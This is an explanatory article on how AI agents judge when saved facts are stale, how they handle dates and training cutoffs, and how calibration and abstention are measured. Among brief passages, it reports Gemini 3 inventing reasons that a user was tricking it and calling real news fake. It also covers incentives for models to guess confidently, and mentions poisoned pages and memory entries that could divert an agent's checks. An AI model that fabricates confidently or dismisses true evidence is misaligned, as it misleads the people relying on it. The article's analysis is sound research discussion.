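If a web page contradicts a saved courier price, the agent has a reason to reread the courier's price table. Usually nothing contradicts the old price, and the harness can detect changes in only some of the agent's sources. The agent then has to decide whether to answer from what it has or check the source again, based on how old the information is and how quickly that kind of information tends to change.

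### When checking pays

Suppose a fact changes at random, at an average rate λ, and the agent read it a time t ago. Divide that time into n short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about λt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). The chance that the fact has changed at least once is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If acting on an outdated fact costs L and looking again costs c, checking pays when

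(1 − e^(−λt)) × L > c

Take a supplier's price that changes every six hours on average, so λ is 1/6 per hour. If the agent read it one hour ago, the chance of a change is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%. Suppose a wrong quote costs the shop €2 and a check costs 10 cents in model time and delay. Skipping the check would cost about 31 cents on average, so the agent should look again. Solving for t gives the age at which checking starts to pay:

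t = −ln(1 − c/L) / λ

Here that is about 18 minutes.

A planet's radius doesn't change on any scale that matters to an agent. Even if astronomers revised the published figure once every 20 years on average, the chance of a revision in the past hour would be about 1 in 175,000. A check would be worthwhile only if an error were at least 175,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of checking.

The rule is a simplification. Many prices change at midnight or on Mondays, so a price read at five to midnight may be out of date ten minutes later. Some changes also cause no error, such as the change in the free shipping threshold for the order of 120, which qualified under both thresholds. The rule also assumes that looking again returns the truth, which it won't if someone has poisoned the page. But the rule does show that an agent needs to know how old an observation is and how fast such facts change.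 The harness can record the age, but the agent usually has to estimate the rate of change from general knowledge.

### The TicToc test

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents make this decision as people would. Their dataset, TicToc, has 76 scenarios. The information changes slowly or not at all in 29 of them (such as an airline's baggage rules), changes from time to time in 25 (such as hotel room availability), and can change within seconds or minutes in 22 (such as share prices). GPT-4o wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up with a tool and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The researchers filtered these automatically, checked them by hand, and kept 1,864.

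Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in the time before the last question. For slow-changing information, the gap is about three minutes, three days or three months. For the fastest-changing information, it is about three seconds, three minutes or three hours. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should answer directly or call the tool again, and they could say that they only leaned one way. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict. People wanted a new tool call in 1,112 of them and a direct answer in 1,904.

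The score is the normalised alignment rate:

NAR = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

When people wanted a tool call, TP counts the cases where the model made one and FN the cases where it didn't. When people wanted a direct answer, TN counts the cases where the model gave one and FP the cases where it called the tool. For example, a model that calls the tool in 445 of the 1,112 cases where people wanted a call (40%) and answers directly in 1,523 of the 1,904 where they didn't (80%) scores 60%, the average of the two rates. A model that never calls a tool scores 50%, the average of 0% and 100%, although it agrees with people in 63% of all cases.

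Without timestamps, the 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best only just passed 55%. This is unsurprising, since the three versions of a conversation look the same without timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, including in cases where people saw no need for a call. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most a few percentage points.

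The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was about the same. They may have used the number of messages as a rough measure of how old their information was. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and only 9–16% contained any word about time.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect.
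- A longer prompt gave worked examples, such as a plant whose soil can't have dried out in five minutes but will have in four days. It helped o3 and o4-mini substantially and most other models hardly at all.
- Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, produced large gains in all five models they trained, none with more than 8 billion parameters. They tested on scenarios that were not in the training set.

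The longer prompt may give the fairest comparison with people, because the human judges were told to pay special attention to the elapsed time, which the survey displayed beside the last message, while the models in the main test had to notice the timestamps by themselves. The gains from training are harder to interpret because the time gaps came from a few fixed ranges. A model could have learned that a gap of seconds never calls for a check and a gap of months usually does, without learning much about how fast particular facts change.

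The score also treats a needless check and a missed one as equally bad, although under the cost rule a missed check can be far worse. An agent that rereads a stable fact wastes only a few cents, so a low score doesn't always mean the agent is unsafe. The models tested are also now old, and GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, which were not included, might do much better.

### Knowing the date without using it

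A November 2026 test suggests that some newer models readily check the time but don't act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May. The notes explained how to prepare and recorded the user's plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. The user returned on a later date and asked how to plan the evening. The agent could call a clock. If it was now June, the agent should not have told the user to prepare, and it could not know whether the user had attended.

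The booking record still matches what the user arranged, so it is not stale in the strict sense, but the advice based on it is out of date.

None of the five models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Four displayed their reasoning, and these four called the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the user's message didn't include the date. After the appointment had passed, 42 of 92 answers that followed a clock call still treated it as upcoming. In 342 of a larger group of 346 responses, the model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342 it still gave advice for the old appointment. These four models could do the arithmetic, since they had answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly.

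Su and colleagues then gave the agents more help and compared the same cases with and without it.

| Help given | Cases compared | Treated as upcoming, clock tool only | Treated as upcoming, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Clock reading already in the context | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Note stating that the date had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

The note eliminated the error, but 54% of the answers given with the note used wording associated with a completed appointment. That figure includes hedged mentions, so it overstates how often agents wrongly assumed that the user had attended.

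The note probably worked better than TicToc's statement of elapsed time because it left the model nothing to work out. A model told that "two minutes passed" must still judge whether two minutes matter for a share price or a baggage rule.

All the cases used the same question and similar notes, written in Chinese, and the words "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old plan made the mistake easy to make. The models also differed greatly. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the expired appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21. Developers can evidently remove this weakness.

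An agent also has to suspect that something may have changed when nobody has mentioned it. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests this with eight leading models that can search the web. In its example, a user asks for a travel itinerary, and Gemini 3.1 Pro includes a museum that a recent event should have ruled out. The news was easy to find, but nothing in the request suggested that anything had changed. A question about the "current" state of something does suggest a possible change, so a model can do well on such questions and still miss changes in ordinary work.

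### Clocks and arithmetic

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model receives tokens and has no direct measure of elapsed time, so an agent has to estimate how long ago something happened from its context. To measure how much this matters, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had taken on 23 tasks that each agent had finished.

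With the full session record, the estimates were close, and Sol's were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues to the time, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Much of the error came from short exam questions. Without those, the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

Misjudging elapsed time by a factor of 5.4 could easily change the decision about whether to recheck the supplier's price. An agent that mistook an hour for 11 minutes would put the chance that the price had changed at 3% instead of 15%, and would skip a worthwhile check.

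*AgentTime* also gave the agents access to a clock and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, on 222 tasks. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Most of the gap between Astra and Fable remained when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses, so it comes mainly from the models. Astra didn't always fill the time with useful work. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish early and then slept. None of these tests measured whether an agent rechecks old facts, but they show that an agent with access to a clock doesn't necessarily use it well.

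When a fact has a stated expiry time, deciding whether it is too old takes only simple arithmetic, but a small model can still get it wrong. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on problems such as whether to reuse or refresh a saved result with a stated lifetime, with four actions to choose from. Without extra training, the model was right 37% of the time, whether or not the prompt included the elapsed time. After training on prompts that included the elapsed time, it was right 98.9% of the time.

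In the main experiment, the researchers fed the elapsed time directly into the model's internal computation instead of writing it in the prompt. After training, the model's accuracy was 93.1%. When they supplied the wrong time, accuracy fell to 33.2%, and the model usually chose the action that would have suited that time. Accuracy was also only 50.7% on problems about usage quotas alone. In training, quotas had appeared only in combination with other rules.

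Siavoshian and colleagues say that ordinary code is more transparent and reliable for simple expiry checks. The harness can therefore compare an observation's age with its lifetime and give the model the result in a note like the one that worked for Su and colleagues. But many sources don't state a lifetime, so the model has to judge how long their information is likely to stay accurate.

### The training cutoff taken for the present

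A model also has knowledge from training, which ends at a cutoff date. If the model treats that date as the present, the apparent age t of its newest knowledge is zero. The apparent chance of a change is then 1 − e⁰ = 0, so the model has no reason to check anything.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured where models place the present in two ways. They asked directly for the current year, and they also had the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely is the present that the model's grammar implies. In 13 models without later fine-tuning, it was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

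Stating a different year in the system prompt changed models' answers about the current year much more easily than their verb tenses. A small model trained to use such a prompt gave the stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its tenses matched that year for only 1.7%. Among the other models tested, Qwen3.5-27B had the best tense result, 53.3%, and it always gave the right year when asked.

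So an agent can state today's date correctly and still write as if it were a year or two earlier. It is less clear whether this leads to wrong decisions, because the experiment measured only the choice of verb and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known example involved Google's Gemini 3. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it said they were fake. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as saying that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". It also listed supposed signs that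 genuine Wikipedia entries were AI-generated.

Karpathy then found that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that after he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines and wrote "My internal clock was wrong". These accounts all rely on Karpathy's own posts about a single conversation.

Some distrust was reasonable, because anyone can fake a screenshot and an attacker might well supply false articles. The larger fault was the model's starting assumption. Suppose a model gives only a 0.1% chance to the year being later than its training data, and the articles are 20 times as likely to look as they do if they are genuine as if they are fake. After reading them, it should put the chance at only about 2%. If it had started from 95%, the same articles would have raised the chance to 99.7%. Starting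 from 95% is much better, since developers release models months after the training data ends and people keep using them long afterward.

An agent with outdated beliefs can mistake true information for poisoned context, and rejecting that information keeps its beliefs out of date. This can happen even when the agent has access to search. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described how Gemini 3 Pro, with search on and the current date in its prompt, reasoned that real news was "almost certainly simulated". It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used time and tokens treating the present as hypothetical. An older model, Gemini 2.5, attributed 2025 dates to a fault in the user's system clock, according to the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. These are individual users' reports, so they don't show how common the behaviour was.

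Researchers at Google DeepMind later traced the confusion in Gemini 3 Flash mainly to fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example responses. They tested for it with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model without the problem. The confusion remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses to those prompts, but not when the responses came from Olmo's training data.

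Deleting the prompts that mentioned dates had almost no effect, apparently because the model picked up the same behaviour from the remaining Gemini responses. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the behaviour. To correct the error, a developer therefore has to include good examples of handling recent dates, rather than just remove the bad ones.

A model that accepted every claim about the present could be misled by false ones. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026), which studies how agents revise decisions when news arrives, warns that they may act on false or hostile news. It recommends verifying the source and asking the user to confirm consequential changes. A poisoned page could also give a false date and lead an agent to treat an expired offer as valid. The harness can prevent this by supplying the date from its own clock in a field that outside content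 can't change.

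## Whether an agent can tell what it does not know

An agent can use a clock to work out how old a price is, but not to tell whether it knows the right price. An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, ask the user or admit that it doesn't know, but it is unlikely to do any of these without some sign that the fact is missing.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether a lamp takes a small-screw bulb. The model may have an internal signal of uncertainty, such as nearly equal probabilities for "yes" and "no". It may report this uncertainty by telling the customer it isn't sure, and may act on it by opening the supplier's page. A model can do one of these without the others. The agents that Su and colleagues tested often noted in their reasoning that an appointment had passed but still gave advice for it.

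A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

About 70% of the answers a calibrated agent gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

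*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models have an internal signal of whether they are right. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models' answers to questions about their own knowledge and their internal activations both helped predict whether they were right. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often it was right after its initial training on text, but less closely after reinforcement learning, so later training can evidently weaken this match.

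### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. A model first learns patterns from its training text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model trained only on this text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Further training could teach it to abstain, by declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so developers who train for high scores teach the model to guess.

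When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a random guess at a birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know", because it is right about once in 365 times.

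They propose to tell the model in each question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns none. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected value when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0, where p is the model's confidence in its answer. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

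For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2). At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. With no penalty, t is zero, and any guess that might be right has a positive expected score.

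The same incentive to guess applies to agents. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, checks whether an agent's program passes a set of tests, so an agent that stops to report an ambiguous requirement scores the same as one that delivers broken code. In *AgentDyn*, Li and colleagues told agents not to ask the user for confirmation. Kalai and colleagues point out that search tools don't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

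This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't test it by training models under the new scoring. The argument also can't explain why models scored on much the same benchmarks differ so widely in how often they guess.

### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

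wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of guesses among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The GPT figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

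| Model | Effort | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if its answers are very reliable. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, 79% at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. The hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Fable's rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, even though about 87% of the answers it gave were right. A weaker model that answered 40% of questions correctly and 6% wrongly, and declined the rest, would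 give equally reliable answers, but its hallucination rate would be only 10%.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort in October.

Other figures called hallucination rates measure something different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% on launch day. The model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%.

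Rates have changed quickly from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower. Argon, which came later, had a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The firm changed its questions in October, so small differences between older and newer figures mean little, but the fall from 88% to 4% is far too large to be explained by the new questions.

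The incentives have also changed, because a developer can now move up a prominent ranking by teaching a model to abstain. The firm's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and another 5% to avoiding guesses, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain on the index to fewer hallucinations.

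### When an agent can look things up

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, whereas an agent can often find out. This changes the threshold. Suppose that a check always returns the right answer and costs c points. Checking then earns 1 − c, and answering at once is better only if

p > 1 − c(1 − t)

With t = 0.75 and a 0.2-point deduction for checking, the agent should answer directly only when it is more than 95% confident. At 80% confidence, it should answer in an exam but look the fact up at work. It should say "I don't know" only if it cannot check or if checking would lose more points than a correct answer would earn.

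Agents often look things up when they plainly lack information they need, but less often when they can make a plausible assumption. In *Experience Rot*, agents new to a tool always searched the documentation when they had no other source for the field names, but they searched in only 70% of runs when they needed to know what a number meant. Earlier success also made agents less likely to search, and their confidence was reasonable until the tool changed.

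Explicit errors help agents notice that they are missing information. *Experience Rot* cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which agents recovered 37% less often from failures that produced no error than from those that did. It also cites a study of commercial services in which requests that broke a rule failed silently for 44 of the 61 rules that existed only as prose in the documentation, and for none of the 111 rules that software could check.

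### When context contradicts training

A model's training and its context may also supply different answers. A poisoned page can mislead a model that always uses the answer from its context, while one that always uses the answer from its training can repeat outdated information, as Gemini 3 did when it kept giving the year as 2024.

Models can trust their context too much, and they can also trust their training too much. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accept coherent outside evidence that contradicts their training. But when the context contains evidence on both sides, they favour the side that agrees with what they learned. *Experience Rot* cites programming studies in which models used outdated functions and had trouble writing code for the library version the user had specified.

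Whether a model should trust retrieved text over what it learned in training depends on the kind of fact and on who could have written the text. If a web page gives a new courier price, the model should normally prefer the page, because prices change and its training data is old. If the page gives a new radius for Jupiter, an error or a hoax is more likely than a real change in the planet's size. A model can learn these expectations in training, but to judge the page it also needs a reliable record of where the text came from.

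### Choosing which memories to check

An agent with a large memory can't reread every source before it acts, so it has to choose which ones to reread. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how models choose.

1. An agent takes over six one-line memories about a business with declining figures. Each memory has a link to the record it came from. One states that a targeted discount led to a loss of customers and must not be used again.
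2. In half of the cases, a later record has withdrawn this prohibition. The memory still contains it, so it is stale.
3. The agent may choose two memories to check. For each, it receives the original record and any newer record that replaced it.
4. A competitor then cuts its prices for the second time, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to choose among five actions.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked whether the prohibition still applied in only 20.1% of episodes. When it had been withdrawn, they followed the stale memory in 116 of 150 cases. All 32 agents that chose to check in those cases made the decision that fitted the current record, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't.

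The wording of the memory seems to have discouraged the agents from checking it. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the prohibition with neutral text, the agents checked the same memory in 66.9% of episodes. They apparently treated a firm rule as settled, although one that no longer applies can do more harm than a vague note.

The number of checks allowed made a large difference. The table compares how often agents checked the prohibition with the rate expected from random choice.

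| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Agents checked the prohibition | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With four checks, the agents checked the prohibition more often than chance would predict, so they did take it into account. But they gave it a low priority and got to it only when they had checks left. These figures measure how often the agents checked, not how often they decided correctly.

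Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the record behind the prohibition. Decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This shows how much a well-chosen check can achieve, but a harness couldn't use this method, because the experimenter knew which memory was stale.

A one-sentence instruction worked just as well in a similar test with three prohibitions, one of them stale. The instruction was to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions the agent was considering. With two checks, the number of decisions that fitted the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. An instruction to check the oldest memories first had no such effect. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory had no clear effect either, perhaps because a date shows that a source has changed but not whether the change matters.

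The results come from two invented scenarios with six memories each, and the stale prohibition always concerned the most tempting action. The one-sentence rule fits that situation exactly but could miss other kinds of stale fact, such as an old address. Models also differed, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, checked the prohibition in all 25 of its episodes in one run. Nakayashiki doesn't claim that the agents' choices were irrational on average, since most rules in a real memory may still hold.

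*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) reports sixteen follow-up studies of memories that name a record to check or give a reason for choosing one. If such hints can lead an agent to check a stale entry, an attacker who can write to the memory may be able to use them to divert the agent from checking a planted one.

### What abstention costs

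Training a model to abstain reduces errors, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose a calibrated model is given 1,000 questions, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The table compares the results if it always answers with the results if it answers only when its confidence is above 75%.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 500 | 500 | 0 |
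| Answer above 75% confidence | 219 | 31 | 750 |

The stricter rule removes about 94% of the errors but also 56% of the right answers. A real model usually loses fewer right answers, because its confidence is nearly total for many answers and very low for others. GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can cut guessing by almost half without losing accuracy, though Artificial Analysis noted that some other models had lost accuracy.

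One way to train this is to reward honest reports of confidence. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), in which the model states a confidence q with its answer. It earns a point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If it is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

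This is highest when q = p, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

Such training improves what a model reports, but not necessarily what an agent does next. When an agent declines to answer a question, it may leave a job unfinished. If the shop's agent refuses to quote a postage price whenever it is less than 95% sure, and doesn't open the courier's page either, it will make few mistakes but be of little use. Accuracy on question-answering tests therefore doesn't show how many tasks an agent would leave unfinished.

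### Training the model or equipping the harness

Some evidence suggests that developers can train a model to recognize what it does not know. AA-Omniscience tests models without a harness that tracks sources, and rates on it range from 4% to 59%, so the difference must come largely from the models and their settings. Preference training also helped all five models that Cheng and colleagues trained to decide when to call a tool again. For facts that a model remembers from training, there is often no alternative to relying on the model, because the harness has no version number for them and can't identify which sentences of an answer rest on a weak memory.

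The case for relying on the harness is that facts can change outside the agent's view. Suppose that 2% of the observations in a context have gone stale without any sign. A perfectly calibrated agent can assign each one 98% confidence, but like the forecaster who always says 30%, it can't tell which ones are stale. By the threshold rule, it would have to decline to use any of the observations if the penalty for an error were more than 0.98/0.02 = 49 times the reward for a right answer. A harness that compares version numbers can identify the stale 2% directly.

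Harnesses also have to present information in a form the model will use. *Experience Rot* cites a study by Engländer and colleagues in which agents seldom acted on useful information they came across during a task. When the task prompt contained such information, they solved 76.3% of tasks at the first attempt, up from 55.9%. Dates alone had little effect in Nakayashiki's test, but in the test by Su and colleagues, a note saying the appointment had passed stopped agents from treating it as upcoming.

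Training looks like the better remedy for facts the model never learned, while the harness looks better suited to handling facts that have changed since the agent read them. Where the harness can't detect a change, it can still require a check before the agent acts. For example, it could make the shop's agent reread the source of every relevant rule before granting a discount or refusing a refund. This adds a few calls per action and works even when the model is confident, but it requires someone to have recorded which rules apply to which actions.
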